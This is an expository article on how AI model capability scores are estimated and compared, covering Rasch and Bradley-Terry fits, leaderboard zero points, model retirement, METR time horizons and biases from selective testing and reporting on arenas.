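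The other weakness is that the fit gives each benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many questions it has. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it gets twice the weight. Suppose a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 50% on another, both with a known difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Least squares matches the average, 61.5%, and gives an ability of 0.47. If the first benchmark is split into two halves and the model scores 73% on each, the average rises to 65% and the ability to 0.63, although the model's answers are the same.

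Fitting individual questions would remove this problem, and Ho and colleagues recommend it as a next step. They used averages because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they wanted a wide range of difficulties so that the index could compare models from 2023 with today's models.

### CAISI's item-level scale

CAISI runs its own tests, so it has the question-level results. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, CAISI (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 AI models on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. It chose the Rasch model because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI reports abilities in Elo points.

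The evaluation's appendix mentions no priors. Without a prior, a task that none of the 35 models solves drops out of the comparison, because the fit gives every model a zero probability of solving it. Tasks that some models solve get only rough difficulty estimates because there are so few models. The standard error is at least 0.34 logits, or 59 Elo points. Jiang and colleagues warn about this problem, and CAISI reduces it by giving every task the same slope.

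The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the abilities.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
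| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Fitted ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the run, so a simple average would be unfair. The Rasch fit can still estimate its ability from the tasks it did attempt. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only a subset of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the fit to predict the rest, so DeepSeek's score on that benchmark is partly predicted.

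DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and its unweighted average across the nine was only about 5 percentage points lower. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Weighting the scores in the table that way widens Opus's lead to about 8 points, because the three nearly saturated mathematics tests then count for a fifth of the total instead of a third.

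These weights bring back part of the splitting problem. In a domain with two benchmarks, splitting one in half would raise its share of the domain from one-half to two-thirds. An item-level fit without weights wouldn't change if someone split a benchmark, but it would give a test of 500 tasks far more influence than a test of 50. Either way, someone has to decide how much each kind of task should count.

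### Why fitted gaps look larger than raw ones

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek implies that its odds of success on any given task are 14 times DeepSeek's. The odds ratios from the raw scores are much smaller, at 4.5 on PortBench and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified.

Part of this discrepancy comes from averaging. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are three logits below DeepSeek's ability and half are three logits above it. DeepSeek would solve 95% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, or 50% overall. A model with 14 times DeepSeek's odds on every task would solve nearly all of the easy half and 41% of the hard half, or 70% overall. Its odds on the whole benchmark would be only 2.4 times DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek already solves most of the easy tasks.

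That explanation easily fits PortBench. It fits SWE-Bench Verified only if nearly all its tasks are either very easy for both models or very hard for both. Alternatively, success on some SWE-Bench Verified tasks may depend only weakly on general ability, which can't happen under the Rasch model. The 14-fold ratio is therefore best read as an average over CAISI's chosen mix of tasks, not as a prediction for each benchmark.

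### The eight-month lag

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier because its ability was similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The two estimates use different benchmarks. DeepSeek did poorly on several tests that it left out of its own report, including PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, which makes an error in running the model less likely.

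DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks would put the model level with Opus 4.6, which is 199 points higher on CAISI's scale. That gap is much larger than the margin of ±28 points. About 600 independent, evenly matched tasks would give a margin that narrow, so it seems to cover chance in the individual tasks but not the choice of benchmarks. The finding that DeepSeek lags on CAISI's suite is solid, but a reasonable suite with more mathematics and less hacking would have given a shorter lag.

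CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to another Chinese open-weight model, using 15 benchmarks and again 35 models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. A separate fit to hacking tasks put it level with Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was about four months behind on those tasks.

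Z.ai, the developer, again gave a more favourable account, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. The three mathematics tests couldn't have shown which account was right, because GLM-5.2 and four other models all scored between 95% and 100% on them. Results on those tests were also 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. If a change like that affects only one model, an item response fit can't detect it and estimates a lower ability for that model.

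An item-level scale can also place a model that has taken only part of the suite. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI did this for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and gave the estimate a wider interval than other models received. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, all of which involve attacking the same piece of browser software. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but a model that is much better or worse at browser attacks than at other hacking would still get a misleading estimate.

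Epoch's estimates of the hacking gap are similar. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that the best open-weight model of October 2026 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two organisations tested at different times, so this is only a rough check, but the agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artefact of one statistical method.

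### Has progress accelerated?

Ho and colleagues used their estimates of model ability to test whether AI progress had sped up. They fitted two connected straight lines to the best ability at each date and estimated from the data where the lines met. The break fell in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a factor of 1.95 and just under the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tried the method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, but not to prove them.

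Epoch has since made the claim more firmly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well each one predicted the next six months. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics questions), the best choice was separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

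Progress has stayed fast since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a gain of about 19 points a year. If the gap between the same two anchors in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper equals 20 ECI points, the paper's rates convert to about 8 points a year before the break and 16 after it.

All these comparisons require a point to represent the same improvement at every level. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

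The objection is that the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve and not from the scores. If we stretched the scale above 140 so that every point there became two, moved the abilities and difficulties together, and bent each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but progress above 140 would look twice as fast. No set of benchmark scores can rule out the stretched scale, so we can prefer the original only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope.

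Ho and colleagues' data only weakly support the S-curve. When they replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line predicted hidden scores about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. Going from 73% to 88% is as big a step as going from 50% to 73% on the S-curve, but only about two-thirds as big on the straight line.

These differences partly cancel out across many overlapping benchmarks, since a model that scores near the top of one benchmark often scores in the middle of another. But some of the links between old and new tests rely on scores near 0% or 100%, where the S-curve and the straight line disagree most. In an older set of results from Epoch AI, for example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-style test. Estimating the 2024 break again with the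 straight-line version would be a direct check.

The choice of tests could also explain the break. More than half of the benchmarks in the 2025 paper came out in April 2024 or later, and most of those cover coding, mathematics or computer use, where reasoning models are especially strong. If the upper part of the scale consists mainly of tasks on which models were improving fastest, progress in general ability will appear to speed up even if progress in other skills did not. Epoch raises a similar concern about its three accelerating measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

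The fourth measure, based on WeirdML alone, showed no acceleration. This fits the objection, because a single test doesn't require joining benchmarks together. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. The test also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The mathematics index, however, uses individual questions and still shows an acceleration, so averaging over whole benchmarks can't be the only cause.

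Separate trend lines for reasoning models predicted later results better than a single line did, so the trend on the tasks these measures cover changed in 2024. The size of the change is much less certain, because a figure such as 90% depends on how the scale is spaced.

CAISI's lag in months avoids the spacing problem because it doesn't require a point at the top of the scale to equal a point at the bottom. CAISI measures the lag by finding an earlier model of equal ability, and two models with equal scores stay equal however the scale is stretched. The lag still depends on which benchmarks go into the fit.

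## What happens to ratings when models and tests are added or removed

Epoch and Arena recalculate their ratings as new results come in, so a model's rating can change even when the model stays the same. A drop of 40 points may mean that the scale has a new zero point, that the new results have improved the estimate, or that the prompts and tasks have changed.

### Moving the zero point

Suppose a leaderboard keeps its average rating at 1,000, and its four models have ratings of 1,150, 1,050, 950 and 850. If a fifth model joins with a rating of 1,200, the average rises to 1,040, so the leaderboard subtracts 40 points from every model's rating.

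| Model | Before E joins | After, with the average fixed at 1,000 | After, with D fixed at 850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,150 | 1,110 | 1,150 |
| B | 1,050 | 1,010 | 1,050 |
| C | 950 | 910 | 950 |
| D | 850 | 810 | 850 |
| E | – | 1,160 | 1,200 |

The gaps and predicted win rates stay the same. Retiring a weak model also lowers the other ratings. If D had left the original four, the remaining three would have averaged 1,050, so each would have lost 50 points. So if ratings are centred on the current pool, an unchanged model's rating falls steadily as stronger models arrive and weaker ones leave. Similarly, if the zero point is the average item difficulty, adding hard items lowers every ability.

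Fang and colleagues list centring the scores and fixing one reference model's score as the common ways to set the zero point in the Bradley-Terry model. Many leaderboards then adjust the scores further. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls multiplying the fitted values by 400 and adding 1,000, to resemble chess ratings, a "purely cosmetic transformation".

Fixing one reference model's rating stops new models from moving the scale, but any change in the reference's estimated ability then shifts every other model's rating. If new votes show that D is 30 points weaker than previously estimated, D stays at 850 and every other model rises by 30. Fixing the average of ten established models, including D, would cut that rise to 3 points.

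When Arena launched its ranking of AI agents in June 2026, it scored each model by how much better its sessions went than those of a baseline mix, typically all the models in equal shares. Suppose four models succeed in 50% of sessions on average, and one of them succeeds in 60%, so it scores +10. If a newcomer succeeds in 75%, the average rises to 55% and the older model's score falls to +5. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena began anchoring these scores to a set of established models on November 18, so that a score "doesn't drop just because the field average changes".

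Fixing the scores of two models, as the ECI does, sets the unit of the scale as well as its zero point. Epoch AI says it may revisit these two calibration points as it adds models and benchmarks.

Fixing a second model's rating would distort the scale of a Bradley-Terry arena, which is already set so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose an arena fixed A at 1,150 and D at 850, and later votes showed that A's lead was really 330 points. To keep both ratings, the arena would have to multiply every gap by 300/330, and a 400-point lead would then mean odds of 12.6 to 1.

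### New results revise old ratings

In the earlier chain of three pairings, A beat B, B beat C and D beat C, and the fit put A 141 Elo points above D with a standard error of 71. Suppose a new model, E, wins 50 of 100 games against A and 60 of 100 against D. E's results alone would put A 70 points above D. Fitting all 500 games together puts A 93 points above D, with a standard error of 41. A and D haven't changed and still haven't played each other, but the added games give a better estimate of the gap between them.

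When an arena removes a model, the effect on other models' ratings depends on whether the arena hides the model's rating or deletes its results. In CoArena's design, Kovuru and Jannu take a removed system off the leaderboard but keep its old battles in the fit to help rate its opponents. If an arena deleted B's games from the original chain, A would have no results left.

A rating should therefore be published with its date and, ideally, the size of the pool. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gives both. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,487 in a pool of 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. Its 107-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is more useful than the score itself, because moving the zero point doesn't change the lead. To measure progress between two models, we should take both ratings from the same fit rather than subtract last year's published rating from this year's.

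The website *Arena AI Model ELO History* tracks models' ratings over time and presents the trends as a way to expose hidden censorship or cheaper, lower-precision versions. Either could lower a rating, but so could a new zero point, new results or different prompts. Open-weight models are a useful check because their weights don't change after release. If their ratings fell by the same amount, the scale probably shifted. A batch fit can also hide a real decline. If a model gets 50 points worse but only a tenth of its votes come after the change, its rating falls by about 5 points.

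### Why chess ratings inflate and a refit doesn't

Chess ratings can drift for a different reason. If both players have the same K, each game moves points from one to the other, so the total changes only when players join or leave. Suppose a junior with a rating of 1,200 joins a pool of 100 established players, improves, and retires at 1,500. The extra 300 points came from the others, who have lost an average of 3 points each without playing any worse, which is called deflation. If the junior had instead retired at 1,000, the others would have gained 200 points in total without playing any better, which is called inflation.

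A batch fit recalculates every ability instead of passing points between competitors, so models that leave can't take points out of the pool or leave extra ones behind. Its comparisons between models from different years can still be inaccurate, because errors add up when it links them through several generations of opponents.

### Changes in what the scores measure

Arena sometimes redefines its tests. Its agent ranking used to measure, among other things, how quickly a model recovered after an error in a command-line call, so a model that made no errors got no credit. On October 12, 2026, Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per call, and many models' scores shifted. In the November 18 update, it also dropped a measure of how often models call tools that don't exist, because leading models now rarely do. An overall score that averages several measures can change when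 one is removed, even if no model behaves differently.

A new source of votes can also change what an arena measures. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May it added these votes to its leaderboards and began adding the earlier ones retroactively. The new battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following. They also had two biases: voters favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit for text and three other arenas, which amounts to:

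logit of a win = difference in ability + position effect + same-company effect

The fit estimates both effects along with the abilities, so a model gets less credit for a win that its position helped it get. Neither term adjusts for the change in prompts, so if one model is better at coding and another at casual conversation, more coding prompts will change their ratings.

Arena's prompts had been changing long before this. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

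### Retiring a model while the prompts change

Singh and colleagues then simulated an arena retiring a model during such a shift. They gave four models, again called A to D, different chances of beating one another on two types of task. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on Task 1 but only 20% of the time on Task 2. The first 1,000 battles were mostly Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2.

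Singh and colleagues ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with D retired after the first 1,000 battles. They fitted both sets of results with Chatbot Arena's own code. Retiring D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C.

Suppose, for example, that nine in ten battles are Task 1 in the first phase and nine in ten are Task 2 in the second. B would beat D 83% of the time in the first phase and 27% in the second. With equal numbers of battles in each phase, B would win 55% overall, which implies a lead of 35 Elo points. If D leaves after the first phase, only the first-phase battles count, and B's lead becomes 275 points. The error can spread to the other models' ratings because D's results help link the models.

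Retiring a model and changing the prompts distort the ranking only when both happen. If the prompts had stayed the same, model D's old results would still have been a fair sample of its performance, and if D had not been retired, every model would have faced the same mix of tasks.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, but it averages over both phases, and a user with only Task 2 prompts would want a third ranking. The simulation also uses just four models and a very large reversal between tasks, so it shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how much it has changed Arena's.

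### How many models has Arena retired?

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models as silently retired by April 2025, meaning the site had cut their share of battles to nearly zero without notice. The site's code officially listed only 47 models as retired. The site had retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models to the arena.

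In its reply, Arena disputed several of the paper's other claims but not the retirement count or the simulation. It promised to explain retirements more clearly and to mark retired models. LMArena then committed in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to recording retired models in a public list from June 15, 2025.

The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena may retire a model if, for example:

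- the public can no longer use it;
- a newer model in the same series is available; or
- several companies offer cheaper models with strictly better Arena scores.

The last rule can make rating errors permanent. An underrated model is more likely to rank below its cheaper rivals, and once it is removed, it gets no new votes that could correct its rating.

Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of a model's rating is about 11 Elo points. Removing a model from new battles is easier than removing it from the fit that produces the ratings, so its old votes continue to affect other models' ratings.

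When a model appears rarely, Arena can correct for this by giving each of its votes more weight. This reweighting doesn't work for a retired model, because there are no votes for it on the newer prompts to reweight.

### Letting abilities change over time

One remedy is to give each model a separate ability for each period, such as a month:

P(i beats j in month t) = σ(θᵢ(t) − θⱼ(t))

Fang and colleagues mention this kind of time-varying Bradley-Terry model as a more flexible way to handle changes over time. Fitting every month separately would waste data, so a common version assumes that abilities change gradually. It subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood:

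Σ (θᵢ(t) − θᵢ(t − 1))² / (2τ²)

Here τ is the typical monthly change in a model's ability. If τ is close to zero, abilities hardly change and the result is nearly the same as an ordinary batch fit. If τ is very large, each month's ratings depend almost entirely on that month's votes. A small τ would suit open-weight models, while a larger one would suit services that companies can update without notice.

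This model still can't detect a change that affects every AI model equally, because adding 50 points to every ability in June leaves all of June's predicted win rates the same. The analyst has to assume that some average ability, or the ability of a reference model, stayed constant from month to month, which is again a choice of zero point.

A retired model gets no new votes, so its estimated ability stays the same but becomes less certain. If τ is 10 Elo points, a year without votes adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Kovuru and Jannu note that two chess-style rating systems, Glicko and TrueSkill, also increase a player's uncertainty during inactivity. In the retirement simulation, a time-varying fit could limit the effect of D's old results on the later ratings of A, B and C, but it couldn't show how D would have done on Task 2.

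A simpler approach is to give old results less weight. Arena does this in its agent ranking to deal with shifts such as those from new models. If the weight halves every 30 days, a session from 90 days ago counts one-eighth as much as a new one. This keeps the ranking closer to current use but widens the margins of error. It also assumes that recent tasks are the ones that matter.

### Retesting a standing panel

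An arena can avoid some of these assumptions by keeping a small panel of models permanently. Open-weight models suit this role because the arena can run the same weights in the same way for years. If the rating gaps between panel models stay steady when the prompts change, the new prompts are probably doing little harm to the rest of the ranking. If the gaps change, a retired model's old rating is a poor guide to how it would do now.

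Checking this takes many votes. If two panel models are evenly matched, detecting a 20-point change in the gap between them would take about 2,400 direct battles in each period, enough to bring the standard error of the change down to 10 points. Those battles use up votes on old models that visitors may not want to talk to.

The panel also needs models at several levels, because a panel of weak models would lose almost every battle against new ones and provide little information. As the field improves, the arena should add stronger panel models well before it drops the weakest, so that the old and new members have time to play each other. Benchmarks can similarly retest the same models on each new set of items, or keep the difficulties of old items fixed, as in fixed-parameter calibration.

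Singh and colleagues instead suggest retiring the lowest-rated 30% of models in each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once their rankings have settled. This would treat the groups more equally, but it would still remove the weakest models in each, leaving them with no results on newer prompts.

### Using human time as difficulty

A more radical remedy is to measure difficulty without using AI models' results at all. METR has skilled people attempt its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take, using estimates where it has no such times. For each AI model, it then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

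P(success) = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time))

METR uses an item response model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, and an AI model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. METR doesn't estimate the difficulties from AI results, and it fits a slope for each AI model rather than for each task.

Suppose an AI model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4 over four doublings of task length, so they halve with each doubling. The odds reach 1 (a 50% success rate) at one hour, which is the model's time horizon. The same curve predicts a 67% success rate on half-hour tasks and 33% on two-hour tasks.

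With this method, an AI model's horizon depends only on its own results and how long the tasks take humans, so adding other AI models doesn't change it. METR can also place a task on the scale before any AI model has solved it, which an ordinary item response fit can't do. A horizon of one hour is easier to understand than an ability of 1.3 logits.

The drawback is that human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Suppose the model above solves 80% of one-hour coding tasks and 20% of one-hour visual tasks. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model solves 50% of one-hour tasks, so its horizon is one hour. If METR changed the mix to three-quarters coding, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise to 65%. If the slope stayed the same, the horizon would rise to about 1 hour 50 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

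An item response fit could correct for this by giving the visual tasks a higher difficulty. Human completion times can't, because people take an hour on both kinds of task. This may partly explain why, as Costa found, METR's horizons changed scale between versions 1.0 and 1.1, even though human times don't depend on the pool of AI models.

Human completion times are also expensive to collect, especially for tasks that take weeks, and they depend on who attempts the tasks. An expert who already knows a codebase may finish much faster than an equally skilled newcomer. If METR counts only successful attempts and slower people tend to give up, the hardest tasks will look shorter than they are.

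### Difficulty beyond human ability

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that tests calibrated on humans or current AI systems soon become circular or saturated. His alternative calculates difficulty from the problem itself. Each item shows the beginning of a sequence, and the AI model has to continue it. The difficulty, in bits, depends on a description of the pattern that generates the sequence:

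difficulty = −log₂(probability of the description) + log₂(number of tokens used)

A fixed language model assigns the description a probability, given the part of the sequence that the test shows. The token count measures how much text a language model processes to work out the continuation from the description. If the description has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the work takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) tokens, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work that a systematic search for the pattern would need. The test's maker starts from the pattern, so a fairly weak language model can check items that much stronger models can't solve.

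Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. Item difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance, and the models' abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. The test could produce checked items across a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest of the twelve, GPT-5 Sol.

These difficulties don't change when AI models join or leave the pool, but they would change if a different language model were used to calculate them. Each calculated difficulty is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a simpler description. Since every item is a sequence to continue, a high score may not carry over to skills such as writing software or holding a conversation.

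## How selective testing and reporting bias corrected scores

Arenas choose which models to compare, and developers choose which results to publish. These choices don't have to be random, but they can bias Bradley-Terry and item response scores if they depend on results that are missing from the data.

### When uneven testing does no harm

Suppose an arena picks each pairing by looking at the votes so far. Each vote then contributes two factors to the likelihood:

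P(arena picks this pair, given the earlier votes) × P(this result, given the two abilities)

The arena's rule uses only earlier votes, which are in the data, so the first factor doesn't depend on the abilities. It scales the likelihood by the same amount whatever the abilities are, so the best-fitting values don't change. Statisticians call missing results of this kind ignorable. The same argument applies to adaptive tests that choose each item based on a model's earlier answers. With enough data, the estimates still get close to the true abilities, provided the fitted equation is right and the results stay connected.

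LMSYS proposed a pairing rule of this kind for Chatbot Arena in 2024. The rule picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be picked as one with 1,000. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, while the rule needed 4,400. The reduction was much smaller for the ratings, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the live site used the rule.

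*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that collects votes inside ordinary chat apps. A new model starts with placement matches, which work like a binary search. It plays a batch of games against the middle-ranked model, then moves to the upper or lower half of the ranking depending on the result. The search stops when the new model wins about half its games or fewer than three candidates remain, so placing it among 40 established models takes at most four or five rounds. After that, the new model mostly plays opponents with similar ratings.

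In simulations with 100 models rated between 400 and 1,400, the arena recovered the true ratings best when it paired models within about 150 points of each other. A wider limit wasted votes on lopsided games, and a narrower one left too few links between strong and weak models. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry equation exactly, so the simulations test how efficient the pairing rule is, not whether the equation fits real votes.

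If the Bradley-Terry equation is only approximately right, the ratings also depend on how often each pair of models meets. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote by the probability that the arena would pick that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance then counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 5% chance. Arena's own reweighting has the same purpose. Neither method can make up for votes that the arena never collected or a developer never released.

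### When developers withhold results

Suppose a developer tests its model on ten benchmarks and publishes only the five most favourable results. Even after correction for difficulty, the benchmarks give slightly different estimates of the model's ability, partly by chance and partly because the model is better at some things than others. If those estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the best five will average 0.37 logits (64 Elo points) above the model's overall ability.

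If a developer tests a model on ten benchmarks and publishes only the five best results, correcting for difficulty can't remove the resulting bias. The correction accounts for how hard the five published benchmarks were, but not for the worse results on the other five, which are missing from the data. These missing results are non-ignorable because the developer's decision to withhold them depended on the scores. Longer benchmarks would reduce only the part of the bias that comes from chance.

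If every developer did the same, comparisons between them would be about right, because the fit would make every benchmark look slightly easier than it is. But a developer that published all ten results would look about 64 points worse than it should.

Missing results are much less of a problem when the reason they are missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. For example, technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini without an ARC-AGI-2 score in CAISI's tests, which is harmless if those problems had nothing to do with the model's ability. Epoch's inclusion rule does depend on the scores, but its index uses all the results of the models it includes. The best protection is for an independent tester to choose the benchmarks in advance and publish every result.

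### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers can also select among models. Suppose a developer tests k variants that are all equally good, and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating equals the true ability plus an error of z standard errors, where z follows a bell curve. The chance that a single error is below z is Φ(z), the area under the curve to the left of z. If the errors are independent, the chance that all k are below z is Φ(z)^k. The slope of that function is the probability density of the largest error, so its average is:

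E = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)^(k − 1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For ten variants, E is 1.54, so the published rating is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table converts this bias to Elo points for an arena where each variant plays evenly matched opponents of known strength.

| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
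|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants because each extra variant is less likely than the last to beat the best score so far. It is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated, as they often are when related models take the same test. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so for ten variants with a correlation of 0.9 it is only 0.49 standard errors.

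In practice, some variants are better than others, and choosing a better one is not a bias. Suppose ten variants have true abilities with a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, and each rating has a standard error of 11. The top-scoring variant will be rated about 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points are a real advantage and 8 are luck.

### The dispute over private testing

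From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on Chatbot Arena. They found 16 more from Meta on the vision leaderboard. They identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions could be wrong. Private testing was certainly common, though, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

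To see how much a developer could gain from multiple submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. The copies' confidence intervals extend about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score. Two identical models with that error would differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

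Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but they report two different results. In the summary, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, 20 variants raise it by about 50. The gain depends on the assumed spread of scores. By the formula above, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while the second requires only 27.

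The arena's operators made this objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They argued that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and mixed real differences between variants with random error. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports that the operators' simulation of identical models, based on real arena data, produced a gain of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so the operators are right that luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points with that many votes. But 11 points is more than the seven that separated the top two models on the November 2026 text leaderboard.

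The operators also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes come in. If a variant's rating is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, 2,000 fresh votes will cut the excess to about 6 points. Discarding the votes that the developer used to choose the variant would remove the excess. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't want, although they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score.

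New votes don't remove the bias if the developer tuned the model to the arena. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick it had tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly released version to the arena as a separate model. Arena's current rules require developers to confirm in writing that a model with an early public score is identical to the one they will release.

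Developers can also use arena data to tune the models they release. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The version trained with 70% arena data won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. This suggests that training on arena data can raise performance on arena-style prompts without raising general knowledge. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

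### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if nobody withholds results. Among models of similar ability, the one in first place is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky, an effect known as the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks.

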